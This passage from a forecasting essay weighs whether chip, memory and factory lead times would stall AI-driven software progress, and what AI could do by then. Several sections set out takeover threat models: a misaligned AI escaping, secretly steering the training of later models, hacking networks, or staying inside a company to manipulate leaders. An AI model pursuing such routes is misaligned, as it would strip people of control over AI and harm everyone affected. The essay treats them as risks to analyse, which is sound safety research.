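Their method relies on prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should respond by buying many more chips per researcher if chips can easily replace people, but the ratio should hardly change if they need both in fixed proportions. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are good substitutes and the pace has no ceiling, while a σ below 1 corresponds to a negative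 ρ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. With computing power as the input, they got 2.58, which would mean no bottleneck. They got −0.10 when they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. In that version, each experiment needs more computing power as the largest models grow. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra AI researchers would be useless without extra chips.

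The two answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, companies shifted their research spending from pay towards computing power. Judged against the falling price, this shift suggests that computing power can replace researchers, but judged against the rising price, it suggests that researchers need computing power to do their work.

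Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The second version also has a serious weakness. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which leaves very little for prices to explain and could push σ towards zero whatever its true value is.

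Ho and Whitfill conclude that better evidence will require experiments. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, near-frontier experiments matter less, and software could progress further before a shortage of chips stopped it. The second test needs enough chips for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could run it.

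### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of chips could hold back software progress in another way, even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, help mainly in large training runs, and training runs stop growing if the stock of chips is fixed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how common this is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested and others they found in the literature together accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs.

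Most of the rest seems to come from algorithms that work better at scale. The LSTM design (long short-term memory, the standard for language models before the transformer) needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding target. Extrapolating to the size of large training runs in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The other big contributor was the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and this correction together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain at 2023 levels of computing power.

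The extrapolation is long, since no model in the scaling experiments had more than 30 million parameters. But if it is roughly right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from computing budgets that grew about fourfold every year. Those budgets would stay almost flat during a software-driven acceleration.

Patel and Han (2026) did hold computing power constant in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using the publicly known methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than doubling each year. The usual estimate for leading language models is a tripling or more each year. Secret methods at AI companies and algorithms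 that need scale could each explain some of the gap.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 calculations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 calculations to match it. The company would report an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To find the gain available on fixed chips, it should train a model with the new algorithms on the 2025 budget of 10^25 calculations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, and their budgets don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much.

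A small correction could still matter, because the median estimate of r is only 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is about a quarter less than 3.3, and cutting r by a quarter would leave it at 0.9, below the threshold for acceleration. But Davidson and Houlden had already reduced r substantially because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, so making both corrections in full might count the same effect twice. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing the comparison that Davidson describes.

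If gains do depend on scale, the size of the chip stock also affects how much room software has to improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that better software could then raise ability much more on a large fixed budget than on a small one. A software-driven acceleration might therefore go further before stalling if it began after several more years of chip purchases.

### Evidence from 2026

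AI progress clearly sped up in 2026. To judge whether a chip shortage could stall software progress, we need to know whether software would have improved as quickly without extra chips.

In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it had fallen to about 0.76 by the time a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

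These figures don't separate software gains from hardware gains. Each is for a different model, and a fall in loss could come from better algorithms, better data or a larger training run. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that involves no acceleration from AI. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the chips it had acquired in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to be better than this one.

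The record fits that account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal in those years, almost entirely through training after pretraining. Mowshowitz also mentions possible measurement problems, including a small test sample and a change in how the models split text. Ord suspects that such problems explain the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

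In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the equivalent curve for Anthropic. Like OpenAI's, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so neither curve can show how much of the overall progress came from software.

METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, because the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed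 the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

This separates the *acceleration* from added compute, but not the progress itself, because Anthropic kept gaining chips throughout. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, which is good evidence about a company that keeps receiving chips but weaker evidence about one that doesn't.

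The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), another LessWrong page, compares Anthropic's rate of improvement, which roughly doubled in late 2025, with OpenAI's, which roughly doubled in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. If Anthropic was just making the same transition a year later, AI systems doing research may have had little to do with the speed-up.

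If AI labour did cause most of the doubling, the result rules out the strongest kind of bottleneck. Davidson (2026) draws this conclusion in *Updates from METR report* and adds that a bottleneck could still appear later, which he had always considered more plausible. In terms of the earlier table, a company that has already doubled its pace through extra labour can't have a ρ much below −1 or a σ of zero. But ceilings of 6, 32 and 1,000 times today's pace fit the 2026 evidence equally well, and they would lead to stalls at very different levels of AI ability.

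### Two kinds of stall

The effect of new chips would depend heavily on why software had stalled. At an efficiency limit, they would add only their own capacity, so another thousandfold gain would take about ten years if the chip stock kept doubling every year.

Under a compute bottleneck, new chips also restart software progress. Many AI researchers would already be waiting to run experiments, so twice as many chips would let software improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast, depending on how much the parallel experiments overlapped. With the same values as before (β = 0.25, and λ at 0.6 or 1), each doubling of the chip stock would eventually bring another 0.3 to 0.5 OOMs of software improvement, on top of the 0.3 OOMs from the chips themselves. A thousandfold gain in effective compute would then take four or five years instead of ten. AI progress would still be much slower than during the acceleration,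 but the second warning window would be about half as long.

| | Stall at an efficiency limit | Stall from a compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| When it comes | After software has made nearly all possible gains | Possibly after 1–3 OOMs |
| What new chips add | Their own capacity | Their own capacity and renewed software progress |
| Thousandfold gain if chips double yearly | About 10 years | About 4–5 years |
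| Could it end without new chips? | No | Yes, if developers move existing chips to research |

If the chip supply grew steadily, the recovery would be slow. The stall could end much more abruptly if chips arrived in large batches, for example when a developer opened a data centre that tripled its computing power.

The stall could also end abruptly if unused ideas had piled up in the meantime. How abruptly depends on which kind of computing power is short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. If experiments are the bottleneck, the researchers have plenty of ideas but don't know which of them work, and would need time to test them on the new chips. If training is the bottleneck, they may already have algorithms that look good in small runs but would show their full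 benefit only in a larger one. The first large training run on the new chips would then combine several years' worth of improvements. If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar happened there in 2026, though the cause was a failure to scale up training, not a shortage of chips.

Proposals to slow AI down deliberately face the same problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers an agreement not to train models below a certain pretraining loss. Companies would still have a reason to look for better algorithms while the limit applied. If the limit were later relaxed or broken, a company could use the algorithms it had accumulated to catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without the limit.

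Larsen and colleagues point out that a company that moves computing power away from research can move it back, and AI progress would then jump. A developer stalled by a shortage of computing power could likewise take chips from the services it sells to customers and use them for experiments and training. It would lose revenue, but it wouldn't have to wait for more chips to be made.

AI would probably be less capable at the start of a compute-bottleneck stall than at the start of one caused by the efficiency limit, so people would have a better chance of still being in control. But they couldn't count on construction times to prolong the stall. They would also need to limit how many chips went into AI research, and each chip they held back would slow software as well as hardware. If they did nothing, software progress could resume as chips arrived and continue until it approached the efficiency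 limit, where it would stall again with much more capable AI.

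## What AI could do by the time software stalls

Forecasts measure software progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. It is hard to tell from these what AI could do when the stall begins, or whether people could still control it. Researchers have two rough ways to convert OOMs into abilities.

### From orders of magnitude to abilities

One way to estimate what AI could do when software stalls is to compare the gains made by then with the gains between past models. A rule of thumb equates 3 OOMs with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Davidson and Houlden make a similar comparison using years. At recent rates, 3 OOMs are about three years of progress, which is the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and also between GPT-3.5 and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. A stall at 1 OOM would come after about a third of such a jump, and a stall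 at 6 OOMs after two jumps.

The other way is to describe the workforce a developer could run on its existing chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a millionfold gain might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden apply this to a company that starts with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts. The table gives their start and end points, with two rows in between calculated by spreading Greenblatt's estimate evenly over the 6 orders of magnitude.

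| Software gain after full automation | Copies on the same chips | Thinking speed compared with a human | Lead over the top human expert, as a multiple of that expert's lead over a median one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 30× | 0 |
| 1 OOM | 95,000 | 38× | 0.5 |
| 3 OOMs | 950,000 | 60× | 1.5 |
| 6 OOMs | 30 million | 120× | 3 |

The total amount of AI thinking rises 4,000-fold over the 6 orders of magnitude of gain, from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion. The rest of the gain improves the quality of the thinking.

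Both conversions are very speculative. The comparison with past models assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving ability as much as before. Davidson and Houlden say this is arguably aggressive, because developers may need to use a lot of computing power to produce good training data, but they add that new algorithms might scale better than today's. Their simulation tracks a single number for how good AI is at AI research, rather than particular skills. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took place well below the level of top experts, and nobody knows what a jump of that size would do above it. The workforce figures depend on one researcher's estimate.

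Even so, the conversions raise a problem for the bumpy scenario. In that scenario, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill place significantly superhuman AI well after software stalls at 3 OOMs. Later the same year, Davidson wrote with Houlden that three years' worth of progress after full automation, or about 3 OOMs, would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad domains.

The two views are compatible if those domains leave out the skills that matter most for seizing power. But Davidson and Houlden start with AI that already matches top experts in every part of AI research. Another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would probably take it well past them, at least in that field. A stall at 1 OOM would be much more likely to leave AI near the level of the best people.

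### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the same stretch of progress into milestones.

| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a developer's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments as well, which makes human researchers obsolete |
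| Superintelligent AI researcher | Outdo the company's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Do at least as well as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Outdo the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The last two milestones have a more concrete test. A top-expert-dominating AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. A superintelligence could do those jobs at its own far higher standard.

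If the even spread in the earlier table were right, AI would lead the top expert by twice the expert's own lead at about 4 OOMs. A stall at 3 OOMs would then come slightly before AI became a superintelligent researcher, and a stall at 6 OOMs would come well after. The two sources measure these leads differently, so this is only a rough guide.

Once AI has automated coding, progress in the model depends mainly on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Further improvements in coding help less and less because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all its experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, and the resulting AI has better taste still. Whether this feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If taste were the only thing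 improving, the median settings would give:

```
Next doubling time = this doubling time × 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ this doubling time × 1.2
```

The 0.248 measures how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows, and the 0.315 measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to returns to software research (r) of about 0.8, though the doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations.

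The full model also includes growth in computing power, so progress continues even where the feedback loop fades. In some runs AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others the acceleration fades first, and AI needs more computing power to become superintelligent. That would be a stall at a fairly favourable point, with AI that has made human researchers obsolete but is not yet superintelligent.

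Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave odds in December 2025 for how long AI would take to get from automated coder to superintelligence.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model alone | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

The columns differ largely because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, making them and automating the wider economy. Lifland thinks this help makes it more likely that AI would reach superintelligence within three years even if software couldn't sustain its own acceleration. A stall could therefore begin below superintelligence and still end fairly soon. The 40% includes futures where progress is slow throughout, so it isn't the probability of a long stall.

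Updates in 2026 changed the expected dates more than the expected time between milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. In an August podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, which fits the earlier odds.

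A larger change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

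Such a large surprise is also a reason to be careful with the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusion. They may have underestimated how quickly AI's research ability grows, which would make a stall below superintelligence less likely. But automating research could also give a one-time gain that produces a fast start and then fades.

### Uneven abilities in late 2026

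A single scale from coder to superintelligence hides large differences between skills. For example, on 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Still, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

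GPT-6 Astra can take over a company's network, but it does much worse on ordinary freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's results from 9 November 2026 put GPT-6 Astra at about 21% and its own Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Both scores are far above the 2.5% that the best agent scored when the index began, but both models still fail most of the projects.

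AI has been most impressive in mathematics. In early December 2026, LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Part of the difference is how easily a developer can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares AI time horizons on different kinds of work. An AI's time horizon is how long a person would take on tasks that the AI completes about half the time. The horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's standard set of tasks. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's set. The same AI can therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of work than on another.

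This unevenness underlies an objection to the AI Futures Model. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show how easily a superhuman AI researcher could become as good as top experts in everything else. People who expect that step to be slow usually argue that it needs data from other fields, which a faster AI researcher can't produce alone. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

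If Tadepalli is right, software might stall while AI is far better than people at research, mathematics and hacking but still mediocre at work that is hard to check. Those weaknesses wouldn't necessarily last through the stall, because companies would keep using AI in other fields, and the data they collected could improve it there without many new chips. AI went from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in about a year, which is a reason not to count on any particular weakness lasting.

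### Takeover-capable AI before new factories

Whether takeover-capable AI would come before massive compute automation, the tenfold expansion of chip production, depends partly on what counts as takeover-capable. Under Greenblatt and Mallen's original definition, an AI is takeover-capable if it has more than a 25% chance of succeeding at a takeover when nobody else has powerful AI, and if there is no plausible way to prevent the takeover by acting on known institutions that people still control, such as the AI company itself. A takeover succeeds if the AI and any human allies end up controlling most resources.

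An AI is takeover-capable if it could take over alone, by helping its developers seize power, or by working with a foreign adversary of the United States. It also counts if it could escape and build a stronger AI that then takes over, or secretly gain control of the training of later models. An AI that could only sabotage safety research doesn't count, and neither does one that would need more parallel copies to take over than its developer's chips can run.

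Greenblatt and Mallen give two probabilities, both on the condition that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040:

- Reaching takeover-capable AI without massive compute automation is *feasible*: about 75%.
- It *happens* that way in practice: about 60%.

The second figure is lower because a developer might expand chip production first even if it didn't need to. The two figures imply that developers would take the shortcut about 80% of the time when it is feasible. Greenblatt and Mallen expect this because a huge expansion of chip production would be slow and difficult. They think they are reasonably likely to revise the numbers, since they are unsure what level of ability a takeover would require and how much money a tenfold expansion would need. They also don't know whether a smaller expansion, perhaps threefold, would already make AI's importance obvious and slow its progress.

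Software-driven acceleration accounts for only part of the 75%. In the discussion under the essay, the reply to a sceptical reader gives about a 50% chance that software could gain more than 500-fold above trend through its own feedback loop. A 500-fold gain is 2.7 OOMs, close to where software stalls in the bumpy scenario. Even if every such acceleration produced takeover-capable AI, other routes would have to supply roughly 25 percentage points. Automation might give software a single large boost with no lasting feedback loop. A new kind of algorithm might allow fast progress, much as reasoning models did in 2024. A developer might buy many more of the chips that existing factories can make, including factories that now make phone chips. Or the developer might have so little competition that it could reach takeover-capable AI slowly.

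An early stall in software would therefore not be enough to keep AI below the danger level, because some of these routes could let a developer reach that level during the stall, without any new factories.

The sceptical reader thought the estimates were too high. The reader argued that AI progress has always come from better algorithms, more chips and more spending together, and that chips have always been slower to scale than algorithms. Since the historical trend already includes that difference, the reader asked why algorithms should suddenly pull ahead just before AI becomes capable of takeover.

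The reply is that AI would change how much labour goes into algorithms. In recent years, algorithms had improved 3 to 4 times a year, while effective research labour grew only about 1.6 times a year and hardware about 4 times. A sudden abundance of AI researchers could greatly speed up algorithmic improvement if labour caused most of it, but would help much less if hardware did. The reply leans towards labour but calls its own argument a bit sloppy, and one of its derivations later needed correcting. The same uncertainty about chips and experiments makes it hard to settle this question and to predict when software would stall.

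Another objection was that existing AI might already meet the definition, because a company or hostile state that was somehow guaranteed to be the only one with powerful AI would have an enormous advantage. The 25% would then come more from the guarantee than from what the AI could do. The reader who raised this proposed asking instead when the theft of a model would become catastrophic, and when an AI seeking power outside anyone's control would. One possible threshold was the point at which preventing the theft, or avoiding the mistake of deploying such an AI, would at least halve the risk of an AI-assisted takeover.

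The reply rejected both alternatives as even harder to reason about, but offered a simpler definition. AI is takeover-capable when plausible action on known, human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer prevent a plausible takeover. The AI might be able to take over by itself, or a human group might be able to use it to seize power almost immediately and then resist any intervention. An AI running secretly inside OpenAI wouldn't count if outsiders could still defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security.

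This version is better for judging a second warning because it depends directly on whether a few months of action would still work. People can still disagree about which actions are plausible. One commenter asked what could prevent China from having more than a 25% chance of takeover if no other country could build powerful AI. Sanctions or sabotage might only cause a delay, so the answer depends on whether a delay counts as prevention.

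Forecasts from late 2026 make the order that Greenblatt and Mallen feared look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is almost as early. On either forecast, very dangerous AI could exist before AI-driven construction adds much to the chip supply. Both forecasts depend on research ability spreading to other fields, which Tadepalli questions.

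### What AI could do without factories

Slow construction would hold back some of the abilities that a takeover might need, but not others.

| Ability | What it needs besides good software | Would slow construction hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Existing chips and network access | No |
| Influencing how developers train later models | A role in AI research | No |
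| Guiding or manipulating company leaders and officials | People who rely on its advice | No |
| Running many more copies | Software gains or more chips | Partly, once software gains run out |
| Defeating armed forces by outproducing them | Weapons and the factories to make them | Yes |
| Surviving without human workers | Robots, power plants and chip factories | Yes |

The first three abilities threaten oversight most directly. Late-2026 models have already shown the first in tests, and AI gets the opportunity for the second as it takes over research. The third depends more on judgement and persuasion, which are harder to measure than hacking or mathematics.

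In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains how the third could be enough. In his scenario, AI advice becomes so obviously better than human advice that within months a company lets its AI make nearly all its strategic decisions. Officials who see others benefiting feel pressure to do the same. A misaligned AI would therefore often do better to stay inside the company than to escape, because it would have the company's chips and could direct some of the most powerful people in the world.

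This route is easier if one company is far ahead. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that with three equally good companies, each AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland agreed that this would make it harder for one group to gain too much power, and that rival AIs could help watch for rogue ones. But a small lead could grow, because chips are worth more to whoever has the best AI, so the leader might buy them from its rivals. During a stall, this would give one company more computing power even if the world's total hardly changed.

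*AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland co-wrote, suggests that slow construction might prevent an open AI takeover but might not prevent the point of no return that comes before it. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and Lifland places the point of no return at around the same time. Industrial expansion follows in 2028 and 2029, at first with AI directing human workers and then with robots building factories that make more robots. In the version where the companies keep racing, AI does not take over openly until 2030, when it has an industrial base that can run without people.

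Life in 2028 and 2029 seems fine in many ways, because the AI has little to gain from hurrying. Lifland doesn't feel strongly about the exact length of the wait. Whether there is a second warning depends more on the order of events. If AI gains effective control before the factories exist, building them delays the open takeover by a few years but gives people no chance to prevent it.

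## How long chips, power and factories would take

The length of a stall depends on how quickly companies could add computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the typical times from the decision to invest until the new capacity is running.

| Way to add computing power | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Put more equipment into an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
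| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Companies can do several of these things at once, so an expansion takes about as long as its slowest part. The estimates assume little help from AI, although a stall would begin after AI had automated its own research.

### More chips from existing factories

The quickest improvement is a better chip design. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks. But an engineer at a Samsung factory in the United States explains in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) that a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips, can take months to go through thousands of processing steps.

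The new chips would then add to a large stock of old ones. Suppose factories make as many chips in a year as already exist. Total computing power would double that year with the old design and triple with a design twice as fast, so after the first year the faster design would give a total only 50% higher than the old one would.

Factories could also increase their yield, the share of chips that work. The engineer builds AI models for this purpose and expects better AI to help a lot with finding the causes of defects. But if 70% of chips already work, removing every defect would raise output by only 43%. AI would also need real wafers to learn from, because a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a factory prints a thousand wafers a day. Leading factories have usually needed one or two years to get a new process working well.

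Larger gains need more equipment. Epoch AI's two-year figure for upgrading a factory includes 12 to 18 months for delivery of the machines, mostly from ASML, and several more months for installing them and raising yields. Until then, AI developers could get more chips only by taking production from other customers, such as phone makers. TSMC had little to spare in 2026. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told journalists in June that customers wanted more than the company could make, according to Lisa Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026).

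### New factories and lithography machines

Epoch AI's figure of 4 to 5 years for a new factory includes time for permits and other preparation. Construction alone took an average of about two and a half years for US chip factories built between 2010 and 2020.

Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October 2026 the company announced another factory for advanced chips in the Taiwanese city of Tainan. TSMC expects production to start there in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months after the announcement. It may have done some of the preparation beforehand, and the factory will take longer to reach full output. Still, an experienced company that repeats a familiar design can apparently move much faster than Epoch AI's estimate.

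The new factories will need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Both increases together would raise capacity by 69%. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October 2026 ASML no longer expected its planned capacity to meet demand and was looking for ways to expand further.

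More money wouldn't quickly increase the supply of EUV machines. An analysis on the investor site Longport estimates that making the chips for a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes about 3.5 of them. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre, so AI developers could afford to pay several times the usual price. But ASML, which makes the machines, depends on a few specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss for the optics, and they also need time to expand.

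### Memory and power

AI chips also need memory, and memory was scarce in late 2026. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia with the fast memory that sits beside its AI chips, warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that customers had already signed long-term contracts for more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Sherri Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung also expected shortages to last for years, because increasingly complex manufacturing slows new capacity.

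Micron, the other big memory maker, was delivering only about half the DRAM (ordinary working memory) customers asked for, as EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) reports. Micron plans to start moving equipment into a new factory in Hiroshima in the second half of 2028, so the factory can't add much supply before 2029.

These forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. In July, Sherri Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) described investors' concern that the new factories could produce too much memory. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half since midyear. If a glut coincided with a stall, AI developers could buy the spare memory at once, which would shorten the wait. During a shortage, a developer could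 outbid its rivals, but that would add very little to the world's computing power.

Power plants are also slow to build, though probably not as slow as chip factories. The largest US plants have taken two to six years, and Epoch AI's estimate is at the low end because AI companies have strong reasons to hurry. Companies also order well ahead. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says much of Google's $180 billion of capital spending goes on deposits for turbines it will need in 2028 and 2029. According to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of the same interview, Patel doesn't think power or data centres will be the ultimate bottleneck, because companies can generate power in many ways and assemble data centres from prefabricated modules.

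Lead times for data centres vary a lot. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI expects Meta's much larger Hyperion to take four to five years. If AI could help every company build as fast as the fastest does now, building data centres would hardly prolong a stall.

### Why large expansions take longer

Epoch AI argues that growth in computing power will slow because every tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. A company that wants a few hundred chips can rent them immediately. One that wants a hundred thousand needs a new building, and one that wants tens of millions may need new chip factories.

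Investors also prefer to grow in steps because they don't know how profitable AI will be. They pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times mean a longer wait before each decision. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035.

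The size of this effect is uncertain. In one passage of its analysis, Epoch AI puts the extra delay at eight months instead of a year, and considers four months plausible. The slowdown applies to a company's total computing power, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by moving chips from other work.

The financial half of the argument would be weaker during a stall. Investors who had just seen AI become a thousand times more efficient would have far fewer doubts about its value, and might pay for several expansions at once. The physical half would still apply, because a larger budget doesn't speed up construction steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

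### The gap on current trends

If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the time it needs for one order of magnitude (OOM) is:

```
Years per OOM = log 10 ÷ log g
```

| Yearly growth in computing power | Time for 1 OOM | Time for 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6× | 2.4 years | 7 years |
| 2.2× (OpenAI in 2025) | 2.9 years | 9 years |
| 2× | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1.5× (roughly Epoch AI's slower path for OpenAI) | 5.7 years | 17 years |

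In Davidson and Houlden's simulation with median inputs, software improves 1,000-fold in 7 to 10 months, depending on how far away its limit is. Hardware would need 7 to 10 years for the same gain if computing power grew by a factor of 2 to 2.6 a year. So on current trends hardware is about ten times slower, and progress would clearly slow once software stopped contributing.

AI could still become very powerful during a long stall, even with no new acceleration. In most simulations of METR's simpler model, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, just from current growth in computing power and steady automation of research. If a chip shortage had caused the stall, new chips would restart software research and shorten the wait further.

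### Could AI build factories faster?

These calculations leave out AI's help with construction, which the Samsung engineer expects to be small. The engineer estimates that if AI could do all white-collar computer work ten times as fast as a person, the industry's capacity for advanced chips would grow by about 17–18% a year instead of 14%, even with capable humanoid robots. After three years, capacity would be only 8–11% higher than without AI.

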